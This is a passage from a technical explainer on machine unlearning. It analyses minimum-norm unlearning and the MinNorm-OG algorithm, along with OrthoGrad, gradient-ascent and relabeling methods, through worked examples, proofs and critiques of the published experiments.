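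Neither r nor s is the minimum width. In the example, s is 2, but a single ReLU neuron with input weights (4, 6, 0) and output weight 1 also gives 4 on e₁ and 6 on e₂. The frozen first layer contains no such neuron. Even among the frozen neurons, s may be more than necessary. If a fifth neuron responded to the two retained inputs with 2 and 3, it could fit both labels alone with an output weight of 2, but elimination might well discard it. Finding the fewest frozen neurons that fit is NP-hard in general, so the exact solution in Theorem 4.4 can take a long time to compute. Elimination is fast but guarantees only a width of s. For the original problem, in which both layers may change, Block and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal width is unknown. Their network satisfies the constraints of their target, a weaker result than the exact unlearning they prove for linear models and linear networks.

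For classification, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie prove that about 4N/d hidden ReLUs, plus four per class, are enough to fit N examples with d input entries each if the inputs are in general position (no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this comes to 106 neurons. A bound equal to the number of retained images would be hundreds of times larger.

This creates a problem for deletion as well. Consider a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained on CIFAR-10. By the result just described, it has enough neurons to fit every image, and with about three million input weights it is overparameterized. Suppose someone asks to have 1,000 of the images deleted. The hidden features of the other 49,000 will normally span all 1,000 dimensions, so s equals h, and any change to the output layer would break the fit on those images. The method therefore returns the trained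 network unchanged, and it still fits the deleted images perfectly. Theorem 4.4 holds here, but it only limits the number of active neurons to 1,000, which is all the network has. The method can change the network only if the hidden layer has more neurons than the dimension of the space spanned by the retained features, which is a much stronger condition than having more parameters than examples.

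The same argument would work for the last hidden layer of a deeper network, but the bound would be looser still. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024) shows that deeper networks with one output need roughly √(2n) to 2√(2n) neurons to fit n generic inputs. For 10,000 examples, that is about 140 to 280 neurons.

### Several solutions with equally few neurons

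The neuron count also doesn't determine which neurons remain. The elimination above removed the first two, but a different choice of pivots would have removed others. In the example, one neuron from each pair must stay, so there are four possible networks with two neurons each. All four fit the retained examples, but their outputs on the forgotten example differ.

| Output weights | Active neurons | Norm of the output weights | Output on the forgotten input |
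|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4), as trained | 4 | 5.48 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 4, 6) | 2 | 7.21 | 10 |
| (0, 6, 4, 0) | 2 | 7.21 | 4 |
| (4, 0, 0, 6) | 2 | 7.21 | 6 |
| (4, 6, 0, 0) | 2 | 7.21 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 2, 3), smallest norm | 4 | 5.10 | 5 |

If the deletion was meant to undo a poisoned label that was too high, the first of the two-neuron networks moves the output in the wrong direction, from 7 to 10. R does not distinguish between the four networks, so the target is not unique. The argument that the target depends on D_r alone therefore fails, because it requires uniqueness.

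The last row comes from projecting the output weights onto the span of the retained features, as in a linear model. This solution is unique once the first layer is fixed, and it has smaller output weights, but it keeps all four neurons and still depends on the features the network learned from all of D.

### What the surviving neurons still contain

After elimination, a neuron with output weight zero has no effect on the output, but its input weights are still stored in the model. Anyone with the parameters could read them or train a new output layer on top of them. Proposition 1 removes these weights by setting row i of A to zero wherever cᵢ is zero. The network's output stays the same on every input because those neurons contributed nothing, and the number of active neurons is also unchanged. Corollary 1 applies this step to the solution of Theorem 4.4, so A has at most s nonzero rows.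 In practice, this amounts to deleting the unused neurons. In the example, the network with output weights (0, 0, 4, 6) keeps only the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

Block and colleagues argue that no trace of the larger dataset remains because the smaller network is less expressive and no longer consistent with training on all of D. This argument has some merit. The two surviving neurons respond to e₁, e₂ and e₃ with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the network's output on e₃ is the sum of its outputs on e₁ and e₂ for any output weights. The labels are 4, 6 and 7, so no choice of output weights could fit all three examples.

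But a network that cannot fit an example may still contain information about it. Here that information is in the surviving rows, which the method leaves unchanged. As in a linear network, plain gradient descent changes each row only by adding multiples of training inputs, so training on e₁ and e₂ alone cannot change a row's third entry. An observer who knows that these entries started near zero can therefore infer from the 1 at the end of (1, 0, 1) that the training data included an input with a nonzero third entry.

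In general, suppose there is one forgotten input x_f and write aᵢ⁰ for the starting value of row i. The row's total change during training, dᵢ = aᵢ − aᵢ⁰, satisfies

dᵢ − P(dᵢ) = bᵢ · (x_f − P(x_f)),

where P again projects onto S_r and bᵢ is some number. Apart from its length, this is the same vector that leaks from a linear model before deletion. Zeroing the unused rows destroys most copies of it, but a single surviving row with nonzero bᵢ is enough to recover its direction. The observer needs the retained inputs and the starting weights, or at least starting weights small enough to ignore. Without them the leak is harder to exploit, though it is still there.

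In their conference slides, Block and colleagues say more carefully that the target reflects only D_r "for suitable R". The number of active neurons is not a suitable R by that standard. The concern also extends beyond small examples. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports that a model's internal representations can keep enough structure after unlearning for an attacker to recover what the developer erased.

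Replacing each row aᵢ of the first layer A with its projection P(aᵢ) would partly repair the problem. The part removed from each row is orthogonal to every retained input x, so aᵢ·x does not change. The hidden features of every retained example, and hence the fit, stay exactly the same for any activation function. In the example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the output on e₃ falls from 10 to 0. The change also satisfies the linearized constraint, but the infinite penalty on changes to A freezes the first layer and so rules it out.

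Projection removes only the part of each row that lies outside S_r. During training, the forgotten example also affected the errors on the retained examples, which changed how much of each retained input every row contains. Projection doesn't remove this influence because it lies inside S_r. If the retained inputs span the whole input space, as 49,000 images with 3,072 numbers each almost certainly would, projection doesn't change the rows.

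## Running the method on a deep network, and how it performed

The proofs for linear and two-layer networks freeze some of the layers so that the linearized constraint becomes exact. MinNorm-OG, the algorithm Block and colleagues propose for deep networks, lets every layer change. It shrinks the parameters in many small steps and repairs the fit after each one by training on retained data.

### The algorithm line by line

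The algorithm starts from θ*, the loss J and a set D_r′ that contains some or all of the retained examples. The developer also chooses a training step size η, a penalty λ and a sample size n. The values of η and λ may change from one epoch to the next, an epoch being one pass through D_r′. The steps are:

1. Set θ to θ*.
2. In every epoch, split D_r′ into batches and carry out steps 3 to 5 on each batch.
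3. Take n examples from the batch and compute the gradient gᵢ of the network's output on each one, at the current θ.
4. Among all changes Δ orthogonal to g₁, …, gₙ, find the one that minimizes ‖θ + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖², and add it to θ.
5. Take one gradient descent step on the loss of the whole batch.

After the last epoch, the algorithm returns θ. In epochs where λ is infinite, it skips steps 3 and 4 and only trains.

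The framework behind the algorithm needs only the model's gradients at θ* from the retain set, as Block and colleagues stress in their abstract. MinNorm-OG needs more, because it recomputes the gradients as θ changes and trains on the retained labels. It never uses the forget set, so a developer can erase those records before running the algorithm. But given the same θ* and D_r′, it does the same thing regardless of which examples someone asked to delete.

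### Weight decay in selected directions

Step 4 has a formula. Let G be the span of the sampled gradients, and split θ into its projection onto G and the rest, q, which is orthogonal to G. Since Δ is orthogonal to G as well, Pythagoras' theorem turns the quantity to minimize into

‖θ − q‖² + ‖q + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

The first term does not depend on Δ. Setting the gradient of the other two to zero gives q + Δ + λΔ = 0, so

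Δ = −q / (1 + λ).

The step leaves the part of θ in G unchanged and multiplies the part outside G, q, by λ/(1 + λ). It removes all of q at λ = 0, half at λ = 1, and a tenth at λ = 9.

Ordinary weight decay multiplies all the parameters by a number slightly below 1. MinNorm-OG shrinks the parameters only in directions that leave the sampled retained outputs fixed to first order. With n = 0, this constraint would disappear and the step would be ordinary weight decay.

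The two-layer linear network from earlier, which outputs 1 on both the retained input e₁ and the forgotten input e₂, shows the difference. Weight decay of 10% lowers both outputs to 0.81. A MinNorm-OG step with λ = 9 also lowers the forgotten output to 0.81, but the retained one only to about 0.994. If s = 1/(1 + λ) is the fraction of q that the step removes, the two outputs become

(1 − s)² on the forgotten input and 1 − (5/9)s² on the retained one.

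For small s, the forgotten output falls by an amount proportional to s, and the retained output falls by an amount proportional to s². Halving the step halves the drop in the forgotten output but cuts the unwanted drop in the retained output to a quarter, so many small steps, with gradients recomputed each time, work better than one large one. A single step with s = 1 is the one-step solution from earlier, which lowered the retained output to 4/9.

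The terms that a first-order approximation ignores get larger with depth. In an 18-layer ReLU network with no bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), shrinking every weight by 1% multiplies the output by 0.99¹⁸, a fall of 16.5%. The first-order estimate is 18%. If every weight shrinks by 10%, the output falls by 85%, but the first-order estimate is 180%, which is far too large. The constraint in step 4 relies on the same kind of approximation, so in a deep network λ probably has to be well above 9 to keep the retained outputs roughly where they were.

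### Where the two steps settle

For squared error, the gradient that step 5 uses on a batch of b examples is

(2/b) Σᵢ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ) gᵢ,

a combination of the output gradients on those examples. Training therefore moves θ within the span of these gradients, while the shrinking step moves it at right angles to the sampled ones. The two steps mostly stay out of each other's way.

Suppose the sample in step 3 were the entire retain set. The algorithm would come to rest only at a perfect fit where q is zero, which means that for some numbers μᵢ

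θ = Σᵢ μᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ).

This is the Lagrange condition for the smallest parameter norm among all perfect fits, so a resting point is a candidate for the target. In a linear model it is the target, but in a deep network the condition can also hold at a local minimum or at a point that is not a minimum, and the algorithm has no way to distinguish these points from the target.

With a smaller sample, the method usually has no fixed point. For example, in a linear model with weights (2, 3) and retained inputs e₁ and e₂, sampled one at a time, sampling e₁ shrinks the second weight and sampling e₂ shrinks the first. Training increases both again, but the model stays short of a perfect fit as long as the shrinking continues, so the method has to end with some epochs of training alone.

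A linear model can still reach the right answer with sampling. The part of θ outside the retained span is orthogonal to every retained input, so it is always part of q, whichever examples are sampled. Each shrinking step multiplies it by λ/(1 + λ), and training never adds to it. With λ = 9, a tenth of it is left after 22 steps and a hundredth after 44. If training then restores the fit, θ ends up very close to the minimum-norm interpolator.

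Something similar holds for the first layer of any fully connected network, because its gradients are multiples of the inputs. MinNorm-OG shrinks the part of each neuron's input weights that is orthogonal to every input in D_r′, at the same steady rate. It therefore gradually makes the repair that was impossible in the two-layer theorem, where the first layer is frozen.

### Several outputs per example

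A classifier has one output score, or logit, for each class. Holding all the logits fixed would take one gradient per class for every sampled example, or 200 gradients for 20 images with ten classes. Block and colleagues use only the gradient of the highest logit, which takes one gradient per example but leaves the other nine logits free to change. If one of them rises above the logit that was highest, the predicted class changes even though the constraint is met exactly, and the training step has to correct the prediction.

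Cross-entropy also causes difficulty because it never reaches zero, so the algorithm has no perfect fit to shrink towards. Training keeps raising the correct score relative to the others, and the final parameters depend on λ, η and when the developer stops.

### Settings

Besides the training step size and the number of epochs, the developer chooses five settings:

- The initial strength is the value of λ at the start.
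- The decay rate governs how λ changes over the epochs.
- The projection period says how often the shrinking step runs at all. With a period of five, for instance, λ is finite in one epoch out of five and infinite in the rest.
- The number of final descent epochs reserves the end of the run for training alone.
- The sample size n is the number of examples per batch whose outputs the constraint protects.

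These choices interact. A small λ moves the model further from θ* in each step but does more damage, which requires a longer projection period or more descent at the end. If the settings are too cautious, the model retains the data it was meant to forget, and the retain loss can't be used to detect this because it is near zero from the start.

### What each step costs

Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing n gradients takes n times the memory of the model. For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, 20 gradients at 32 bits per number take about 0.9 GB. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, 20 gradients at 16 bits per number take 280 GB, compared with 14 GB for the model.

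Computing time is less of a problem. Block and colleagues find the projection with a QR decomposition, which takes on the order of d·n² operations for d parameters and a sample of n examples. A descent step on a batch of B examples takes on the order of d·B. They call the extra computation negligible when n is below √B, so a sample of 20 would need batches of more than 400. They also skip the shrinking step in many epochs, which then take no more computation than ordinary training.

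The projection can be computed without storing all the gradients at once, because it depends on the products gᵢ·gⱼ and gᵢ·θ, which are sums over the layers. A program could add up these products layer by layer, discarding each layer's gradients as it goes, then solve a system of n equations for the weights of the gᵢ in the projection and compute the weighted sum directly. This would lose accuracy when two gradients are nearly parallel, as the closed form does in linear regression. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou et al., 2025) also reduces computation for a related constrained problem, approximating the solution with a single backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes a gradient.

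### When only part of the retain set is available

The algorithm shrinks both what the model learned from the forgotten examples and what it learned from retained examples missing from D_r′, because it cannot distinguish the two without access to the forget set.

Suppose a linear model has θ* = (2, 3, 1). The retained examples are e₁ with label 2 and e₂ with label 3, and the example to forget is e₃ with label 1. The developer has stored only e₁. A step with λ = 1 gives (2, 1.5, 0.5), and repeated steps approach (2, 0, 0), which is the minimum-norm interpolator of D_r′. This removes what the model learned from e₂ as well as from e₃. The correct answer was (2, 3, 0).

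If an example is in D_r′ but not in the current sample, later training steps can restore the model's fit to it. An example outside D_r′ is protected only by its resemblance to other examples. If the missing data follow the same pattern as the available data, the model keeps most of what it needs. Its performance is likely to drop most on rare cases that only a few retained examples covered.

The developer can limit this damage by stopping early or raising λ, but both leave more of the forgotten data's influence in the model. No setting of λ makes the algorithm shrink the third weight in this example faster than the second. The algorithm would need the forget set, or more of the retain set, to determine which of the two to keep.

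### No exactness theorem for deep networks

The evidence for using MinNorm-OG on deep networks is experimental. None of Block and colleagues' theorems applies to it there, and they leave such models to future work. There is no proof that the alternation converges, that a model it converges to has the smallest norm, or that the result is close to a retrained network.

### Removing poisoned points from a curve

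In the first experiment, Block and colleagues trained a shallow network, with one number as input and one as output, on 50 retained points from the curve y = sin(x) and 5 poisoned points with label 1.5. The inputs lie between −15 and 15. After unlearning, they measured the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve over that interval. The table gives the median over 20 trials.

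| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the retain set | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| The same with added noise | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| The same with a ridge penalty | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| NegGrad+ (descent on retained, ascent on forgotten data) | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

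MinNorm-OG has the lowest median in every column. At 10 epochs, the results vary widely between trials. The middle ten of MinNorm-OG's 20 scores range from 1.10 to 6.02, compared with 2.62 to 7.48 for retain-set training. At 1,000 epochs, its middle ten range from 0.64 to 1.24, compared with 1.04 to 2.43 for retain-set training.

The ridge row is the most informative comparison because a ridge penalty also favors small parameters and lacks only the orthogonality constraint. At 10 epochs, its results match plain retain-set training to two decimals, including the spread, so the penalty had almost no effect. After 1,000 epochs, it still had not reached the error that MinNorm-OG reached in 100. This is probably because a strong ridge penalty worsens the fit everywhere, so the penalty is usually kept weak, while the orthogonality constraint lets MinNorm-OG shrink the parameters more.

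The absolute scores are less impressive. A network that outputs 0 everywhere would score 1.00, because it is never more than 1 away from a sine curve. The median score for MinNorm-OG is slightly worse than that at 100 epochs and only somewhat better at 1,000. The fitted curves may still have been good overall, since the score is the largest error anywhere in the interval.

But it does make the score hard to interpret. A network that still outputs 1.5 at a poisoned point is at most 2.5 away from the sine curve there. The median of 3.38 after ten epochs of retain-set training must therefore come from elsewhere, such as a swing between two data points or near the edge of the interval. Shrinking the parameters tends to flatten such swings whether or not the poisoned points caused them, so some of the improvement may be smoothing that has little to do with forgetting.

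A network retrained on the 50 clean points would show how much error is unavoidable, but the paper's table doesn't include one. The conference slides do plot a retrained network beside MinNorm-OG after 100 epochs, along with retain-set training and ℓ1-sparse unlearning.

### Forgetting colors

For the second experiment, Block and colleagues made red, green and gray copies of the images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks to predict both the content and the color of each image. The retain set has only gray images, so a network trained on it alone would learn to recognize the content and always answer "gray" for the color.

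They scored each unlearned network on two measures. Retain quality is the network's accuracy on gray test images. Forget quality is the mean squared difference between 1 and the probability the network gives to gray, over images of all colors, so lower is better. A network that still tells the three colors apart perfectly would have a forget quality of 2/3 if there are equally many images of each color. They ran every method with many settings, took the median of five trials for each setting, and plotted each method's Pareto frontier, the results that no other setting of the same method beats on both scores.

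MinNorm-OG had the best frontier on both datasets. Methods that mainly train on the retain set often left the network close to the original, accurate on gray images but still able to distinguish colors.

Color is almost ideal for MinNorm-OG to forget, because the retained images never use it. If a gray image has the same value in its red, green and blue channels, the output gradient with respect to the first layer is also the same for all three. Training on gray images therefore cannot change how the first layer responds to differences between channels, which are all that separate red from green. The part of the weights that responds to these differences lies entirely in q, so the shrinking step reduces it every time. This also holds for convolutional layers, because every patch of a gray image is gray. The separation would be less clean when deleting one person's photographs from a collection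 of similar ones.

On CIFAR-10, every method had trouble keeping its accuracy on gray images. The retrained network does well on them, so deletion alone doesn't explain the loss. Recognizing an airplane or a frog takes many features that the network learned from the whole training set. A constraint that protects a few outputs per batch probably lets some of these features decay faster than a short run of training can rebuild them. MNIST digits are much easier to relearn. The loss of accuracy is the more serious weakness for practical use, because CIFAR-10 is a small and easy dataset by current standards.

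Both scores measure only the model's outputs, so they cannot prove that the information is gone. For example, replacing the color prediction with a constant "gray" would give a perfect forget score without lowering accuracy, even though every hidden layer would be unchanged.

### Collapsing to a simpler rule

The third experiment comes closest to the problem of choosing among perfect fits. Block and colleagues took the zeros and ones from MNIST and assigned each digit a different color. Every digit in the retain set has its assigned color, while those in the forget set have the wrong color. A network trained on all the data has to classify by shape, since color doesn't predict the label. On the retain set alone, shape and color both predict the label perfectly, but color is easier to learn, so a retrained network classifies by color.

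The original network therefore fits the retain set as well as the desired network does. To test which rule a network follows, the researchers relabeled the training images by color and measured its accuracy on the new labels. A network that relies only on color has an accuracy of 1. Several methods, including gradient ascent and training on the retain set with noise, stayed at or near 0.5. The table shows the median accuracy of the other methods over five trials, with access to 1% or 10% of the retain set. SCRUB trains the network to stay close to the original's outputs on retained data and to move away from them on forgotten data.

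| Method | 1%, 5 epochs | 1%, 8 epochs | 1%, 10 epochs | 10%, 5 epochs | 10%, 8 epochs | 10%, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the retain set | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The same with a ridge penalty | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

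MinNorm-OG reaches this score first, but NegGrad+ matches it by 8 epochs and SCRUB by 10. On a dataset this small, three to five more epochs take very little compute. MinNorm-OG's more useful advantage is that it doesn't train on the forgotten images, while the other two methods do.

The effect of partial access in the linear example is a reason for caution about the method's success here with 1% of the retain set. Every retained image in this experiment illustrates the same rule, so the simplest network that fits 1% of them is also the simplest that fits them all. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that 1% would be enough on a varied dataset.

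Individual trials tended to end at one of two extremes, with the network either switching to color or going back to shape. With five trials, a different result in a single run can therefore change the median a lot. For MinNorm-OG, the middle three trials scored the same in five of the six columns. In the sixth, with 10% of the data and 5 epochs, one of those three scored only 0.85.

### How much the comparisons establish

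Block and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the evaluation measure. All the methods had this advantage, but MinNorm-OG has more settings than plain retain-set training and so more chances to find a good combination. Computing the scores also requires knowing the right answer in advance (the sine curve, the constant "gray", the color rule). A developer with a real deletion request has no such answer to tune against and can't use the retain loss instead. The tables therefore show how well each method can do with good settings, which may be quite far from what a developer would get.

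Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, define a procedure for tuning several published methods using validation data. They also find that the methods' performance depends on the width of the network and on whether the aim is to protect privacy or remove a bias. Width matters for MinNorm-OG because its argument rests on overparameterization, so one would hope to see its lead grow as networks get wider. The aim matters too, since all three of its experiments require a visible change in behavior, which is closer to removing a bias than to protecting privacy.

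The experiments also use networks and datasets far smaller than those for which retraining becomes too expensive, and in most of these cases a developer would just retrain. The conference version goes somewhat further. The slides of Block and colleagues list class unlearning on colored versions of CIFAR-10 and of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The color-rule experiment now uses CIFAR-10 instead of MNIST digits, and the comparison includes SalUn, a method that changes only selected weights. TinyImageNet is the harder test of the accuracy problem because the network has to distinguish many more classes while it forgets.

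There is no evidence on how the method performs on language models, where it would face several obstacles. Storing 20 gradients would take 280 GB of memory. Because a language model has an output at each position in a text, constraining the update to protect even one document could take thousands of gradients. The retain set is also usually most of the training data, and a developer can revisit only a small part of it, so much of what the model has learned would lie outside D_r′, and the shrinking step could alter it.

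## Other ways to choose the change: ascent, projection and relabeling

MinNorm-OG chooses its change by shrinking the parameters. Most other unlearning methods work from the loss. They raise it on the forgotten examples, keep it low on the retained ones, or do both. Theorem 2.1 of Block and colleagues covers every update of the form

θ* − M_r ∇J(θ*; D_r) + M_f ∇J(θ*; D_f) + ξ.

Here ∇J is the gradient of the average loss on a set of examples, ξ is random noise with mean zero, and M_r and M_f are positive semidefinite matrices, which can rescale a gradient but never reverse it. This form includes a step of gradient ascent or fine-tuning, any mixture of the two, and influence functions. As noted earlier, the update at a perfect fit is only noise.

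The average loss has one term for each example. If the model fits an example perfectly, no other parameters can make that term smaller, so the term's gradient is zero. Both averages consist entirely of such terms, so their gradients are also zero and remain zero when multiplied by a matrix.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a gradient at the perfect fit, which excludes absolute error because it has a kink there. It also covers only a single update, computed at θ*. A second update would start from θ* + ξ, where the gradients are no longer zero. In a linear model this helps very little, because training on the retained examples corrects only the part of ξ inside the retained span S_r. The part of θ* outside S_r, which carries the trace of the forgotten data, remains with some noise added.

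Repeated ascent from a nearly perfect fit moves the model, but not in a useful way. The earlier three-parameter example has a retained input (1, 0, 0) with label 2 and a forgotten input (1, 1, 0) with label 3. Training gives the parameters (2, 1, 0), and correct deletion gives (2, 0, 0). Suppose training stopped with an error of 10⁻⁶ on the forgotten example. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each ascent step multiplies that error by 1.2, so it passes 1 after 76 steps and keeps growing. The sign of the leftover error determines whether the output rises or falls, and it is unrelated to what a retrained model would do. Each step also changes the output on the retained input by half as much as the output on the forgotten input.

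### One ascent step that provably unlearns

The theorem does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because that loss never reaches zero at finite parameters. Its gradient on a well-fitted example is tiny but nonzero, so a large enough step along it can still change the model. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) prove in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that one such step can be enough for unlearning.

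They study classifiers with two classes, labeled 1 and −1, trained with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the similar exponential loss. With these losses only the direction of the parameters settles, and it tends to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem,

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The main one is that θ is a weighted sum of output gradients,

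θ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ), with every αᵢ ≥ 0,

where αᵢ can be positive only if example i lies exactly on the margin. This closely resembles the condition at which MinNorm-OG would come to rest, with a margin in place of a perfect fit.

A model retrained on the retain set would approach a KKT point of the problem for that set alone. Melamed and colleagues therefore count unlearning as successful if the new parameters point in nearly the same direction as an approximate KKT point of that problem. They measure the gap with ε, the error in the weighted sum; δ, how far examples with positive αᵢ may lie beyond the margin; and τ, the difference in direction (one minus the cosine of the angle).

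The gradient of the loss on the deleted example is a multiple of the gradient of the model's output on that example, so an ascent step of the right size subtracts the example's term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining terms are a weighted sum over the retained examples, which is the form a solution to the smaller problem must have.

The retained examples must also keep their margins, which requires the inputs to be nearly orthogonal. In the three-parameter example, which is a regression but has the same algebra, (2, 1, 0) is the sum of the two inputs. Removing the forgotten input leaves (1, 0, 0), which outputs 1 on the retained input instead of 2. Projection would raise the retained input's coefficient from 1 to 2, but the ascent step leaves it at 1. If the two inputs were orthogonal, the coefficient would not need to change.

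For n training examples, the theorem for linear models requires the inner product of any two inputs to be at most κ/(4n), where κ is below 0.1 and the inputs have length close to 1. With ten examples, the limit is at most 0.0025. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, so the inputs would need well over 160,000 entries each. The theorem for two-layer ReLU networks assumes fixed output weights, requires κ to be at most 0.01, and also divides the limit by the number of neurons. Photographs of similar objects have inner products far above these limits.

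For a two-layer network that starts exactly at a KKT point, the guarantee is

ε = 23κ/√n, δ = 22.6κ/n and τ = 82κ/n.

With 100 examples and κ = 0.01, these are 0.023, 0.0023 and 0.0082. The last value, the bound on τ, is loose. If all the examples contribute about equally to θ, removing one of 100 nearly orthogonal terms changes the cosine by only about 0.005, so the trained network would meet the criterion at these values with no unlearning. The bound on τ is smaller than that change only if κ is below about 0.006. The result for linear models is more informative because one version of it has τ = 0. The unlearned model must then satisfy the approximate conditions itself, and the trained model fails them by a wide margin.

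The right step size depends on the deleted example's coefficient, which the developer must find, and it can be very large. Suppose a linear model outputs 10 on an example with label 1. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal and have length about 1, the coefficient is also about 10. The slope of the logistic loss at that output is about 0.000045, so the step size has to be about 220,000. In an experiment with ten points in 1,000 dimensions, Melamed and colleagues found that step sizes far from the prescribed one gave a worse approximation. To delete several examples, they still take one step, but with a separate coefficient for each example.

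They also show that the step need not harm accuracy. For high-dimensional data from two opposite clusters, both the original and the unlearned network classify new points correctly with high probability. Hardly any of these conditions held in the sine-curve experiment, where ascent drove the error to 1,700. That experiment used a regression loss, single-number inputs and many ascent steps.

### Ascent that spares the retained examples

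If the inputs are far from orthogonal, a developer can make the ascent step orthogonal to the retained data instead. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OrthoGrad. At each step, OrthoGrad computes the average loss gradient on a batch of forgotten examples and a separate loss gradient for each example in a batch of retained ones. It then subtracts from the forget gradient its projection onto the span of the retain gradients, and ascends along the remainder. To first order, this step does not change the loss on any retained example in the batch.

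The full method also mixes in some ordinary descent on the retained batch and trains only a small set of added low-rank matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights.

Shamsian and colleagues justify the projection geometrically. If the retain gradients are linearly independent, the parameter settings that keep every retained loss at its current value form a smooth surface, and the projected gradient is the steepest direction along it. This argument fails at a perfect fit under squared error, because the retain gradients are all zero and constrain nothing. The constraint used by Block and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses gradients of the output instead of the loss.

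MinNorm-OG and OrthoGrad have nearly the same constraint, but MinNorm-OG shrinks everything the constraint leaves free, whereas OrthoGrad changes only what affects the forgotten examples. This difference matters most when the developer has stored only part of the retain set. In the earlier example with weights (2, 3, 1), the developer had kept only e₁ and wanted to forget e₃. Norm reduction also set the second weight, which fitted the missing example e₂, to zero. Projected ascent moves only the third weight, because the forget gradient is a multiple of e₃, so the second stays at 3 and the model still fits e₂.

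But ascent has no natural stopping point. The third weight should go from 1 to 0. Ascent would either push it past 0 or increase it from 1, depending on the sign of the leftover error, whereas norm reduction moves it toward 0 and keeps it there. OrthoGrad therefore needs a separate stopping rule. When the images to forget are chosen at random, Shamsian and colleagues stop once accuracy on them falls to the original model's test accuracy. This is a sensible estimate of the accuracy a retrained model would have on those images, though many different models would match it. Block and colleagues similarly object that earlier projection methods still combine ascent and descent on the loss, and so have the weaknesses of both.

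The most striking results come from speech recognition, where Shamsian and colleagues made Whisper-Tiny, a small speech model, forget one speaker from a collection of recorded English speech. They used 10% of the other recordings as the retain set. The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong, averaged over five choices of speaker. The GDR-GMA method projects averaged gradients.

| Method | Test recordings | New recordings of the forgotten speaker |
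|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| SCRUB | 100 | 100 |
| GDR-GMA | 32.5 | 94.8 |
| OrthoGrad | 14.0 | 98.5 |

OrthoGrad did by far the least damage to other speakers. Projecting against each retained example gave a mean test error of 26.9%, compared with 29.4% for projecting against their average, and its results varied far less between speakers. Restricting the per-example version to low-rank matrices lowered the error to 16.4%, and adding retain-set descent lowered it to 14.0%. Most of the drop in mean test error therefore came from limiting which weights could change.

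Retraining without the forgotten speaker's recordings wouldn't produce a 98.5% error rate on that speaker, though. The retrained model would probably transcribe them about as well as any other speaker missing from its training data, with an error rate near 11%. The experiment shows that a developer can selectively disable a capability. The speaker may want that, but it is a different goal from removing the influence of their recordings.

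On ImageNet, the goal was closer to that of retraining. OrthoGrad was used to make a standard network forget 5,000 random training images, with 10,000 retained images available. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 79.0% to 70.0%, close to the original test accuracy of 69.8%, while test accuracy dropped to 67.6%. SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forgotten data, did better at forgetting a whole class. It reduced accuracy on the class to zero and kept test accuracy at 69.1%, compared with 0.5% and 67.3% for OrthoGrad. None of these comparisons includes a properly retrained network, because the "retrained" baseline was trained on only the 10,000 retained images and reached a test accuracy of 5.7%.

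OrthoGrad also uses a lot of memory because it stores one gradient per example. Low-rank matrices help here too, because they cut the trainable parameters in a vision transformer from 86 million to 884,000. With that network, OrthoGrad took 2,657 seconds to forget random images, compared with 1,105 for GDR-GMA and 11,829 for the slowest method based on clustering.

### New labels for the forgotten examples

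Another common approach is to relabel the examples to be forgotten and continue training. The new labels create errors, so the gradients no longer vanish and the parameters change. Developers have used random wrong labels or the outputs of an untrained network. *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) works out which labels would lead exactly to the retrained model.

Their theory covers a linear model on random features, which is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. If training started at θ₀, the right label for a forgotten example with features x_f is

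new label = x_f · (θ₀ + P(θ* − θ₀)),

where P projects onto the span of the retained features. The developer then trains from θ* on the retained examples with their true labels and the forgotten ones with the new labels, and reaches the retrained model.

The expression in brackets is the formula for the retrained model from the earlier discussion of nonzero starts, so the right label is the retrained model's prediction. Training from θ* reaches the retrained model because training can only add combinations of the training inputs, and the retrained model is the only one that differs from θ* by such a combination and fits all the relabeled data. In the three-parameter example with a start at zero, the new label is 2 instead of 3, and training moves (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0). A new label of 0 would lead to (2, −2, 0).

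In a linear model, the relabeling is also unnecessary. The developer needs P(θ* − θ₀) to compute the labels, and adding θ₀ to it already gives the retrained parameters. Yang and colleagues present the formula as needing no explicit knowledge of the retrained model, which is true only in the sense that nobody has to retrain.

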